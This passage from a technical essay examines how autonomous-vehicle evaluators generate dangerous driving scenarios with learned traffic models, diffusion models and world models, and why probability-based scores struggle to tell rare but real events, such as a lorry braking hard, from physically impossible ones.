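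Evaluators want dangerous scenarios, which the recordings rarely contain. They therefore have to push the model away from the ordinary driving it has learned, and the further they push it, the less reason its training gives them to trust the result.

### Searching inside a learned traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, a program that searches for crashes inside a traffic model instead of moving the cars directly. The traffic model is a variational autoencoder. During training, one neural network compresses each road user's path into a short list of numbers, called a *latent vector*, and a second network, the decoder, turns the vectors back into paths. The set of all possible vectors is the *latent space*. A third network estimates how probable each vector is, given the map and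 the last two seconds of traffic.

A small change to a vector may make a car turn slightly earlier or brake slightly harder. As long as the vector stays near those that real traffic produces, the decoder should return a realistic path.

1. The program takes eight seconds of real traffic, keeps the first two fixed, and finds the vectors that reproduce the other six.
2. It decodes the vectors into paths and lets the tested driving program drive among them.
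3. It adjusts the vector for the tested car until the traffic model's copy of that car drives like the real program. The search follows the slope of its objective, and it can calculate a slope through the copy but not through a driving program whose code it cannot inspect.
4. It adjusts the other vectors to bring some road user closer to the copy. Penalties discourage improbable vectors, large departures from the recorded scene, and collisions with anything else.
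5. After repeating these adjustments, it holds the other road users to their paths and looks for a path on which the tested car avoids the crash. If it finds none, it discards the scenario.

The penalty for improbable vectors is supposed to keep the scenario plausible. For N road users with vectors zᵢ, it is

−(1/N) Σ γᵢ log p(zᵢ), with γᵢ = 1 − δᵢ

where δᵢ is the share of the attack that falls on road user i. The share depends on distance. If one car comes within 2 metres of the tested car and the only other car within 5 metres, and we count just those two moments, the nearer car has a share of e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁵), or 95%. Its γ is then 0.05, so the search almost ignores how improbable its driving is.

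Rempe and colleagues deliberately relaxed the penalty for the car that causes the crash. Their recordings contain no collisions, and with the full penalty they found it difficult to make any car hit the tested one. The traffic model therefore keeps the other cars realistic but puts little constraint on the car that causes the crash, whose behaviour an evaluator would most want to check.

They point out that even this car stays physically plausible, because the decoder passes every path through a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel, so it can't slide sideways or turn on the spot. But the model describes only geometry, not grip. At 20 metres per second, a sideways acceleration of 56 metres per second squared corresponds to a turning radius of 20²/56, or about 7 metres. An ordinary car can turn that tightly at parking speed, so a bicycle model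 with no limit on forces would allow version C, leaving only the decoder's training to prevent it.

For their main comparison, Rempe and colleagues built a baseline that changes the acceleration of one chosen car without using the traffic model. Both methods started from scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded driving, and tried to cause a crash with a car that followed its recorded path. The table covers the scenes in which both caused a crash.

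| | Baseline | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Attacker leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance from the nearest recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Improbability under the traffic model (negative log-likelihood) | 963 | 323 |
| Program finds a way to avoid the crash | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE did better on every measure. The largest difference was in improbability, but it is the least convincing because the score came from the same traffic model that STRIVE used in its search. The accelerations and the distances from recorded paths are better evidence because they don't depend on that model's scores.

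STRIVE also found a real fault in a simple rule-based driving program, which had no way to change lanes. The program crashed in 27.4% of scenes after STRIVE changed them, compared with 1.2% before, and many of these were head-on or rear-end collisions that it could not escape without changing lanes. Tuning the program on dangerous scenes as well as ordinary ones cut its crash rate on unseen dangerous scenes from 68.6% to 51.4%, but raised it on ordinary scenes from 4.6% to 6.0%. Rempe and colleagues avoided that increase by giving the program a second set of parameters for dangerous moments, which cut its crash rate on the dangerous scenes to 54.3% and kept it at 4.6% on the ordinary ones.

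### Steering a diffusion model towards danger

Evaluators can also steer diffusion models. Researchers add noise to example paths step by step and train the model to remove it. To generate a new path, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, so an evaluator can influence each step without retraining the model.

Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, in *DiffScene*, steer an attacking car in this way. At each step, the model predicts a slightly cleaner path with mean μ and variance Σ. The software shifts the mean and draws the next path from

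N(μ + Σg, Σ), with g = ∇J

where J scores how well the path serves the test and g is the direction in which that score rises fastest. The score adds three weighted terms. The first rewards coming close to the tested car and hitting it, the second rewards stopping that car from finishing its route, and the third rewards driving at a normal speed. After each step, the software resets the start of the path to the attacker's true position, so that the path remains connected to the scene.

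Across three types of junction encounter in the CARLA simulator, the tested programs crashed in 85%, 87% and 79% of runs with this method, compared with 72%, 73% and 68% with the best of six other generators.

DiffScene measured realism by comparing the attacker's driving with ordinary driving. One measure was the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the values in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For accelerations, the distances were 0.37, 0.38 and 0.48, compared with 0.47, 0.55 and 0.59 for the next best generator. DiffScene's attacks were therefore closer to ordinary driving, as well as more dangerous.

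But the ordinary driving was simulated. Xu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on 6,995 paths driven by reinforcement-learning programs in CARLA, and the comparison paths also came from such a program. The experiment shows that steering can keep a scenario close to the model's training data, but it can't show that the scenario resembles anything on a real road.

Phoolari, Kara and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation*, because they trained their model on 200,000 scenes from Waymo's open dataset. Their model plans for all the surrounding road users together and replans every tenth of a second, so these road users can react to the tested car. To create dangerous scenes, the software alternates between changing the attacker's plan to endanger the tested car and changing the tested car's plan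 to escape. They ran the same 100 scenes with these adjustments at three strengths and measured how far the accelerations and jerks (changes in acceleration) were from the recorded ones.

| Steering | Attacker hits the tested car | Attacker leaves the road | Impact speed | Distance from recorded motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 18.9% | 2.8% | 4.2 m/s | 0.53 |
| Medium | 33.6% | 3.9% | 6.1 m/s | 0.58 |
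| Strong | 47.8% | 5.8% | 7.8 m/s | 0.66 |

The more dangerous traffic was therefore only somewhat less realistic. Simple rule-based traffic had a distance of 0.80 in the same study, though on a different set of scenes.

The measure probably understates the problem, because it averages over all road users and all moments. The simulation can include 64 road users for eight seconds. If one of them does something impossible for half a second, that is about a thousandth of the data, so the average will hardly change even if a crash depends entirely on that half second.

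The unsteered model is also less faithful to real driving than you would expect from its training. In its simulations, 4.8% of road users collided with something and 3.3% left the road within a few seconds. Real drivers crash far less often. Training on 200,000 real scenes evidently did not teach the model to avoid collisions as reliably as people do, so some of the crashes in a steered test may come from the model's ordinary errors.

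*Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) adds an explicit physical check. Its method runs the diffusion process in a latent space like STRIVE's, generates several versions of each scene, and penalizes those whose forward or sideways acceleration exceeds a limit. A bicycle model has no such limit on forces. Because the check is only a penalty, an infeasible version can still be selected if it does well enough on the rest of the score.

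On nuScenes scenes, their attacker hit a rule-based driving program in 38.2% of cases, against 22.7% for STRIVE, and left the road less often (11.5% against 18.9%). But it hit other cars in 5.7% of cases, against 0.9% for STRIVE. An attacker that hits other cars on its way to the tested one is hardly more realistic, even if it stays on the road more often.

Researchers who train a generator in a simulator have no recording to compare its output with. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*, therefore judge realism partly by whether speeds and accelerations follow a normal distribution. This test is weak because speeds in real city traffic have a second peak at zero from stops at red lights, and an absurd driver's speeds could easily be normally distributed. Li and colleagues calculated these scores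 for the version of their generator that avoids collisions. The version that seeks collisions raised the rate against one driving program from 5.7 to 20.8 per kilometre, but they illustrate its realism only with example scenes.

### Generating what the sensors would record

STRIVE and its successors generate paths on a map, so they test a car's planning but not its perception. A *world model* generates the sensor data itself. The simulation starts from a recording or a description. The driving system receives the images and chooses how to steer and brake. The world model then generates what the sensors would record after those actions, and the cycle repeats.

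In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Genie 3 is a general-purpose world model that generates interactive 3D environments, and it learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and ordinary videos don't contain those measurements.

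Waymo makes the clearest case for training simulation models on general video. It says that most simulation models in the industry are trained only on recordings from each company's own cars, which limits them to what those cars have encountered. A model also trained on general video can simulate events that the fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road, and a flooded suburban street with furniture floating in it.

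Engineers can control the simulation in three ways.

- *Driving actions* determine what the tested car does. An engineer can replay a real encounter and see what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of giving way.
- *Scene layout* sets the roads, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users.
- *Language* changes the weather or the time of day, or creates a whole scene from a written description.

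A world model that responds to driving actions addresses a weakness of older simulators that reconstruct a scene from recorded images. When the simulated car strays too far from the original route, those simulators have no images of what it would see there, and the rendered image breaks down. The model can fill in the missing views, but they are made up, and more of the scene has to be made up as the car gets further from the recorded route.

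Waymo's announcement contains many examples but no measure of physical accuracy. How much this matters depends on the test. Testing whether the car recognises an elephant and slows down mainly requires the elephant to look right in the camera and lidar data. Testing whether the car can stop in time on a flooded street also requires the simulation to get the stopping distance right, and realistic-looking water is little evidence that it does.

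### How well video models obey physical laws

In *Physion-Eval*, Du, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to look for physical errors in videos generated by five leading models. The experts found at least one error in 83.3% of the videos shot from a third-person view and in 93.5% of those shot from a first-person view, the view a car's cameras have. They counted small errors as well as large ones, and each video re-created a real clip chosen because it showed a clear physical process.

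Other researchers measure the motion directly. This is difficult because a generated video has no known scale, so a ball that crosses half the picture could have fallen one metre or ten. *Principia* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing two objects in the same scene. If two blocks of different mass slide down the same ramp with the same friction, they should reach the bottom together, whatever the scale.

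*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 40 tasks, from pendulums to melting ice, and tested eight models on 1,280 videos. For a falling object, the test is whether the distance fallen grows with the square of the time. A video earns up to 15 points for visual consistency and up to 85 for physics. It can earn the physics points only if the objects stay consistent enough to measure. Synthetic videos with correct physics scored 97.5 out of 100 on the physical measurements, so the measuring software works at least on clean animations.

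| Task | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax-H3 | Nvidia Cosmos 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels in connected vessels | 97.0 | 98.2 | 97.7 |
| Rolling ball | 75.6 | 45.8 | 28.8 |
| Free fall | 29.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| Collision of two equal masses | 25.4 | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Average of all 40 tasks | 57.8 | 54.9 | 42.5 |

Seedance 2.5 had the highest average of the eight models. All of them did well on the connected vessels, where the liquid only has to end up level, and poorly on falling and colliding objects, where speeds have to be right at every moment, as they must be in driving tests.

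The free-fall results also show that good visuals are weak evidence of accurate physics. Every free-fall video passed the visual check, but the models' average score was 26.6. Since a video that passes earns 12 to 15 points for consistency alone, the average physics score must have been only about 14 to 17 out of 100.

A low score could still mean that the scene was hard to generate rather than that the model got the physics wrong. To separate these explanations, *PhysQ2QBench* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses increasingly precise questions about the same scenes. For falling balls, the questions are whether a released ball falls, whether it lands later when released from higher up, whether the lower of two balls lands first, whether one ball's distance and time obey the law of free fall, and whether the fall times of two balls have the right ratio.

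They score a measured ratio R against the predicted ratio R* as

exp(−|log(R/R*)|)

so a ratio that is twice or half the correct value scores 0.5. The two proprietary models averaged 0.76 for measurements on a single object and 0.67 for comparisons between objects. A score of 0.76 corresponds to a ratio about a quarter too small or a third too large. An error of that size in a stopping distance could turn a near miss into a crash, or a crash into a near miss.

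They found that in about three quarters of the videos from MiniMax-H3 and Seedance 2.5, objects in the same scene behaved more alike than the law predicts. The typical MiniMax-H3 video showed only 17% of the predicted difference between objects, and the typical Seedance video showed 33%. If a driving world model had the same tendency, a loaded lorry might brake almost as sharply as a small car, and a test that depended on the lorry's longer stopping distance would be too easy.

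Cui and colleagues also tracked the two models' accuracy over the course of a video. Across four laws of motion, agreement fell between the middle and the end in six of the eight cases. Waymo also says that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and it has built a more efficient version of its model for long scenes.

Some of the apparent errors could come from the measurements. An object that moves towards or away from the camera changes size in the picture, which can make a true ratio of 4 look like 3.67. Cui and colleagues correct for this, and their correction reduced the average error in relative depth from 12.5% to 4.6% on motion-capture recordings. The remaining error is too small to explain why the models keep only a third or less of the predicted differences.

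Defenders of driving world models can reply that the eight models Gao and colleagues tested are general video generators. The eight did not include Genie 3 or Waymo's version of it, and a model trained further on driving recordings has learned from many examples of cars braking. That is a good reason to expect better physics in ordinary traffic, but a weaker one for the tornado and the elephant, where Waymo says the model relies on what it learned from general video. Evaluators most need a world model for scenes like these, and driving data does the least to correct its physics there.

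Robots allow a more direct check, because a robot arm can repeat a task many times at little risk. An evaluator can run several control policies in the world model and on the real arm, then compare their success rates. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of attempts on the arm, and in 50%, 40% and 30% of attempts in the world model. The world model's results rank the policies correctly, which is enough to choose the best one. But they put that policy's failure rate at 50% when the true rate is 20%, so they can't be used as a safety estimate.

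Agreement on common failures is also weak evidence that a world model is accurate about rare ones. If the arm drops an object once in a thousand attempts, a comparison with a hundred real attempts will probably include no drops. The world model could then be badly wrong about the event that matters most, and the comparison would not reveal it.

### Starting from real records

Under a stricter version of the argument, only scenarios that start from a real event count. An evaluator who begins with a recorded crash knows that at least that crash is possible.

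*RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding; Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses recorded crashes to decide how an attacking car should behave. The researchers began with about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents and used image-recognition software to estimate how everyone moved. They then removed videos that were too poor to analyse, that showed too little of the lead-up, or in which the crash was unavoidable. About 144 crashes remained, involving 385 road users.

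The researchers labelled each road user's behaviour as safe, neutral or unsafe, depending on whether it made the situation better or worse. The most common unsafe behaviour was failing to react, which 83 road users did, while 20 swerved dangerously and 14 braked dangerously. An adversarial search is unlikely to find this pattern because it rewards a car for steering into the tested one, whereas many real crashes involve somebody who does not react.

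RCG turns these examples into a score in three stages.

1. A neural network learns from a large collection of everyday driving to place similar behaviour close together and to keep safe and unsafe behaviour apart.
2. The researchers adjust the network with the 385 examples from real crashes.
3. For each new scene, a separate model trained on ordinary driving proposes 32 paths for the attacker. The software keeps the six that come closest to the tested car and picks the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour.

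Stoler and colleagues replaced the scores in two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, with this one. The attackers became less extreme. In SEAL, the distance between the attackers' accelerations and the recorded ones fell from 0.160 to 0.117, and the tested cars got through 39.1% of the scenarios, up from 33.2%.

Training on the milder scenarios worked slightly better. The average success rate of driving programs rose from 36.8% to 40.4% with CAT and from 39.8% to 42.8% with SEAL. The gain came mostly from cars leaving the road less often, and crash rates hardly changed. The programs were weak and completed only about half of the ordinary scenes, so it is uncertain whether a good driving system would benefit in the same way.

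Real crashes influence RCG less than its name suggests. They affect which path the software chooses, but a model of ordinary driving generates the paths it chooses from. If that model never generates a path that enters a motorway by the exit ramp, RCG can't select one, even if the crash videos show several. SaFeR has the same limitation, because a traffic model supplies its attacker's moves.

Reconstructing a particular crash in simulation, as Waymo did with the fatal crashes in Chandler, keeps more of the original event. Stoler and colleagues object that building scenarios by hand from accident patterns takes a lot of work and expertise and covers only a few types of crash. Also, once the tested car does something the original driver did not, the record no longer shows how the other driver would respond, so the evaluator has to model that driver's behaviour. A reconstruction therefore shows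 that the danger was real up to the point where the tested car departs from the record, but it doesn't show that the simulated ending is realistic.

Video footage is easier to obtain. The Waymo World Model can convert a video from a dashboard camera or a phone into a simulation of what Waymo's own sensors would have recorded. Waymo says this gives the highest degree of realism because the simulation comes from actual footage. That is fair for what the camera saw, but the model has to infer the lidar distances and everything outside the camera's view. Waymo's examples are drives through scenery in Norway, Utah and Death Valley, so they don't show how well the conversion works for a crash.

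The most serious objection is that records contain only events that have already happened and that somebody reported or filmed. Surveillance cameras cover some junctions well but miss most country roads. People seldom report near misses, although these would show how a dangerous situation can end safely. Records of human drivers also leave out situations that arise only because a car has no driver, such as a pedestrian stepping out because they trust the car to stop.

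Small collections of crashes can miss even familiar types. A random sample of 144 crashes has a 24% chance of missing a type that accounts for one crash in a hundred, by the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to miles without a death. An evaluator would need about 300 crashes to reduce that chance to 5%, or about 30,000 if the type accounts for one crash in ten thousand. Stoler and colleagues kept only about one video in seven, and their selection was not random, so they would have to start with far more videos than that.

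An evaluator who accepts only recorded manoeuvres will therefore reject version C of the cut-in, but also any real manoeuvre that no camera has yet filmed.

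## Can a probability score tell a rare event from an impossible one?

A fitted traffic model gives a probability even to manoeuvres that nobody has filmed, but it can give a real event the same low probability as an impossible one. In that case, an evaluator cannot remove the impossible event by setting a minimum probability without also removing the real one.

### Two accelerations with the same density

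Consider a loaded lorry on a level road. Suppose its recorded accelerations average zero with a standard deviation of 1 metre per second squared, and a researcher fits a bell curve to them. The density (the probability per unit of acceleration) is then

p(a) = e^(−a²/2) / √(2π)

The formula contains only a², so braking at 5 metres per second squared and speeding up at 5 metres per second squared have the same density, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. A loaded lorry can brake that hard in an emergency. To speed up that hard from 20 metres per second, a 40-tonne lorry would need 4 megawatts (40,000 × 5 × 20 watts), about ten times what its engine can deliver.

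The recordings may not correct the mistake. Under the bell curve, the lorry brakes at 5 or harder in one sample out of 3.5 million, so a million samples will probably contain neither braking nor acceleration that hard. The curve's tails are extrapolated from ordinary driving, which provides little information about the limits of the brakes or the engine.

### Why high density does not mean realistic

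Density is also misleading at the other end of the scale. Suppose a recording lists the lorry's acceleration 100 times, and treat the values as independent draws from the bell curve. Real accelerations are not independent, but this keeps the arithmetic simple. The density of the whole recording is proportional to

e^(−r²/2), with r² = x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀₀²

The density is highest when all 100 values are zero. But the square of each value averages 1, so r², the sum of the squares, averages 100, and about 95% of draws have an r between 8.6 and 11.4. At r = 10 the density is only 2 × 10⁻²² of its peak, but draws still land there because the volume grows so quickly with distance from the centre. In 100 dimensions, doubling the distance multiplies the volume by 2¹⁰⁰. The chance of a draw within one unit of the peak is about 2 × 10⁻⁸⁰. The model would therefore practically never generate the recording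 with the highest density, in which the lorry holds its speed exactly.

Density also depends on how we describe the data. Suppose the gap x between two cars follows an exponential distribution with density e⁻ˣ, so that the smallest gaps look the most normal. If we record y = e⁻ˣ instead, the same traffic has a density of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, and no gap looks more normal than any other. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a change of variables can give every point an arbitrary density, even if the model is perfect. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the change multiplies both by the same factor. Importance sampling weights are such ratios, so the change doesn't affect them.

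### High likelihood for unfamiliar images

The density a model gives to a data point is usually called the point's *likelihood*. Researchers long assumed that a model would give low likelihood to data unlike its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with a flow model, a type of generative model whose likelihoods can be calculated exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then measured the likelihood it gave to photographs of house numbers.

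The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the photographs 3.464, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is a factor of about 2³³⁰⁰ in density. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect. A model trained on house numbers, however, gave the animals and vehicles a lower likelihood. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the problem arises particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data.

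Later models have the same problem. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) reports that diffusion models gave their highest likelihoods to blurry images and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Many researchers have therefore replaced likelihood with reconstruction error. They add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) proves that this score can also rank unfamiliar images as more normal than familiar ones, if the noise is easy enough to remove from the unfamiliar images. The paper combines the score with a measure of how strongly the model's internal features respond to small changes in the image, which improved detection.

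### Typicality

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues proposed a test that also rejects data whose likelihood is too high. The *entropy* H of a model is the average of −log p(x) over its own draws. A data point x is *typical* if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some chosen margin ε. For the 100 accelerations this becomes |r² − 100| / 2 ≤ ε. The all-zero recording misses the average by 50, about seven times the usual spread, so the test correctly rejects it.

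But the test uses only r. A recording with one value of 10 and 99 zeros passes perfectly, as does one where every value is 1. The test also treats the lorry's braking and acceleration alike. Adding a single sample of 5 or −5 to an otherwise ordinary recording raises −log p by about 12, less than twice the usual spread, so both versions will often pass. If the lorry brakes or speeds up at 5 for ten samples, −log p rises by about 120 and both versions fail.

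*What makes an image realistic?* (Theis, 2024) gives an even simpler counterexample. All sequences of fair coin flips of a given length are equally probable, so all of them are typical, including the one that is all heads. Theis concludes that a realistic example should be typical, but that being typical isn't enough to make it realistic.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) compares a new test with likelihood and typicality. The test uses a recent type of flow model to turn each image back into noise, then checks whether that noise looks like independent draws from a bell curve. The figures below are the probability that an unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

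| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| Animals and vehicles | Faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | Animals and vehicles | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| Faces | Animals and vehicles | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |

The noise test is clearly better overall, though it still separates faces from animals and vehicles poorly. In the comparison with house numbers, the images that typicality ranked as most alien were real CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. The noise test made similar mistakes on images with large plain areas. An evaluator can set the overall false-alarm rate in advance, but the false alarms may still fall mainly on unusual real images, which are the equivalent of tail events.

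### Comparing possible with impossible events

House numbers are possible but unfamiliar to a model trained on animals. A method that detects them perfectly could still delete every real event missing from its training data. Other researchers have directly compared possible events with impossible ones.

*LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 video models on pairs of rendered videos that looked alike except that one broke a physical law, for example by letting a ball bounce too high. It estimated the likelihood of each video from how well a model could remove noise from it. The best model gave the impossible video the higher likelihood in 43.6% of pairs and the worst in 60.8%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models tended to do better, and the lowest error rate for a swinging pendulum was 13.3%. Newer video models may have improved on these results. But the possible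 videos showed ordinary events, and rare events would probably be harder to tell from impossible ones.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models gave to improbable and impossible sentences. In one pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. Only the explorer could do this, but the brake is more closely related to the topic. On pairs of this kind, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and larger models did no better.

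*Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports a more encouraging result. Probabilities from neural language models clearly separated improbable, impossible and inconceivable events as groups, with examples such as baking a cake in an air fryer, in a freezer and in a sigh, respectively. The two findings are compatible because probability can track possibility on average even if a related word reverses the order in a particular pair. But an evaluator who filters scenarios one by one needs the order to be right in each case.

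Hu and colleagues also asked people to rate how likely the events were. People gave impossible and inconceivable events equally low ratings, near zero, yet they could readily sort them into the two categories. They must have used knowledge that the ratings didn't capture.

### Theis's universal critic

Theis explains why even a good generative model is not enough to measure realism. P(x) is how often the model P would produce x. To judge whether x is realistic, we need to know how plausible it is that x came from P rather than from some other process. That depends on how well the other processes explain x, and P contains no information about them.

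Theis's proposed measure is

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. With logarithms to base 2, U is also in bits. Information theorists call this quantity *randomness deficiency*. Theis calls it a *universal critic*, because it gives high values to unrealistic data without having to know which process produced them.

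Every sequence of a thousand fair coin flips has a −log P of 1,000 bits. A very short program can print a thousand heads, so the critic gives that sequence a score close to 1,000. An ordinary irregular sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so its score is close to zero. The critic therefore detects a faulty coin simulator that neither probability nor typicality would reveal.

The formula is also a comparison of two explanations. Theis writes K(x) as −log S(x), where

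S(x) = Σ πₙ Qₙ(x)

is a weighted mixture of every distribution Qₙ that a computer could calculate, with larger weights πₙ for simpler ones. So U(x) = log [S(x)/P(x)], and a high score means that some simple alternative explains x much better than P does.

No program can calculate K exactly, but the size of the image file after ordinary compression can be used instead. Theis cites earlier work in which this correction almost eliminated the problem with unfamiliar images. Bomatter and colleagues found it less dependable. It raised the detection score for house numbers from 0.105 to 0.782 for the model trained on animals and vehicles, but lowered the score from 0.179 to 0.077 for the model trained on faces.

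### How a tail event scores

Even an exact critic would not separate a tail event from an artifact if P gave both the same probability. The average of 2^U(x) over draws from P is

Σ P(x) × S(x)/P(x) = Σ S(x) ≤ 1

By Markov's inequality, the probability under P that U reaches k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. For example, a score of 20 bits or more occurs at most about once in a million draws. The score therefore limits how often an event happens under the model, but it doesn't show whether the event is possible.

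We can calculate scores for the lorry by rounding its acceleration to tenths and replacing S with a simple alternative in which 256 values, from −12.8 to 12.7, are equally likely. Each value then takes 8 bits to describe.

| Acceleration | Probability under the bell curve | −log₂ P | Score | Possible under the lorry's own power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0.04 | 4.6 bits | −3.4 bits | Yes |
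| −5 m/s² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 22.7 bits | 14.7 bits | Yes |
| +5 m/s² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 22.7 bits | 14.7 bits | No |

Using the true Kolmogorov complexity would hardly change the comparison. A program that prints one acceleration can print its opposite with one extra instruction, so the two complexities differ by at most a few bits. The same applies to a whole recording with all its signs reversed.

Many of the tail events that evaluators want also have short descriptions, such as "the lorry brakes as hard as it can", and an event that is both improbable and simple gets a high score. Even if the model were exactly right about traffic, the bound would allow up to 95 in every 100 million manoeuvres to score 20 bits or more, and a filter that deletes everything at or above that score would delete them all.

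This difficulty comes from using a fitted model as P, not from Theis's argument, which concerns whether x plausibly came from P. Under the true distribution of traffic, the impossible acceleration would have an infinite score and hard braking would have a finite one.

### How far better models narrow the gap

The best reply is that nobody has to use such a crude model. If the bell curve is right about braking, a billion independent samples would contain about 290 cases of braking at 5 or harder and none of the impossible acceleration. A flexible model could learn from this that the two tails differ. By the rule behind Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures, zero cases in a billion samples would put the rate of such acceleration below about 3 in a billion with 95% confidence, roughly a hundred times lower than the rate of such braking. More data can therefore separate rare events from impossible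 ones, but only if the rare events are common enough to appear in it. An event that happens once in ten billion samples would probably be missing from these recordings, so they could not distinguish it from an impossible one.

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) show in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that likelihood is the best possible detector if the unfamiliar data are spread uniformly. The lorry's table makes this assumption, so its scores rank the accelerations by how improbable they are. But artifacts in generated traffic are unlikely to be spread uniformly, because the generator has learned to imitate real driving.

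Recordings contain errors too. In *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that 28.9% of the recorded paths in a large driving dataset broke the limits they set on acceleration or curvature at some point, which they attribute to noise in the data. A standard neural network trained on these recordings broke the limits in 89.1% of its predicted paths. Training on more data of the same quality could therefore lead a model to predict impossible movements as if they were normal.

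An evaluator can also judge a whole batch of scenarios at once. Theis extends the critic to B examples and shows that, if they come from a faulty generator Q, the average score per example is at least

D(Q‖P) − (1/B) log(1/π_Q)

where D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between generator and model, and π_Q is the weight of Q in the mixture. The second term shrinks as the batch grows, so even a complicated fault eventually becomes detectable.

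Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) used a simpler comparison of batches in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*. They checked recorded and generated motorway manoeuvres against the same limits on vehicle motion, to distinguish errors introduced by the generator from aggressive driving it had correctly learned. The pass rates differed by about five percentage points or less for five of the six types of manoeuvre. For the sixth, in which a car crosses several lanes to the left in one movement, 84.3% of the recorded manoeuvres passed, compared with 74.5% of the generated ones.

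The generator evidently introduced some of the failures in those lane crossings. If it also reproduced the real failures at their recorded rate, only about 38% of the generated failures are surplus (9.8 of 25.5 percentage points), and the comparison doesn't show which ones. Matching pass rates don't prove quality either, because a generator could replace real extremes with an equal number of artifacts. The method also assumes that the batch should resemble ordinary traffic, but evaluators often deliberately generate more dangerous scenarios than ordinary traffic contains.

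The most direct remedy is to build physics into the model. Abouelazm and colleagues added information about the edges of the road and a layer that converts accelerations and steering into a path within fixed limits. The share of infeasible paths fell from 89.1% to zero, while the average error of the best of six predictions rose only from 0.88 to 0.95 metres.

How much this helps depends on the limits. Abouelazm and colleagues allow any acceleration between −8 and 8 metres per second squared, so their layer would accept a lorry that gains speed at 5 metres per second squared. Mammen and colleagues' friction limit, 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, would also allow it. Both limits are plausible for tyre grip, but a lorry's engine isn't powerful enough to accelerate it that quickly.

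### Information that separates the two cases

The missing information about the lorry is its mass and engine power. At 20 metres per second, a 400-kilowatt engine can accelerate a 40-tonne lorry at no more than 400,000 / (40,000 × 20), or 0.5 metres per second squared. Engine power doesn't limit braking, because the brakes only have to remove energy. Tyre grip decides whether version C of the cut-in is possible.

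The evaluator also has to know what caused the movement. A loaded lorry can briefly gain speed at more than 5 metres per second squared if another loaded lorry hits it from behind. A check that looks at one vehicle alone would therefore delete recordings of a real kind of crash.

Knowledge of the simulator can also help. Suppose engineers have found a bug that makes vehicles jump forward in one sample out of 10,000 but never makes them brake. Speeding up at 5 is then several hundred times more probable as a result of the bug than under the bell curve, while the bug cannot explain the braking. The ratio of the two probabilities separates the cases because the engineers have supplied one specific alternative to the bell curve. Theis's critic compares against every computable alternative. The engineers' method works only for faults they already know about.

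Physical facts like these cannot show whether anyone would drive in a certain way. One reliable recording proves that people do. If no recording shows it, an evaluator can only put an upper limit on how often it happens, and no number of recordings can bring that limit to zero.

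## Which checks of realism hold up?

No single score separates rare events from impossible ones, so evaluators use several checks. They compare a batch of generated traffic with recordings of real traffic, compare simulated crashes with crash records, and have people or models judge individual scenarios. Regulators also want evidence that the simulator itself is credible.

### Comparing whole distributions

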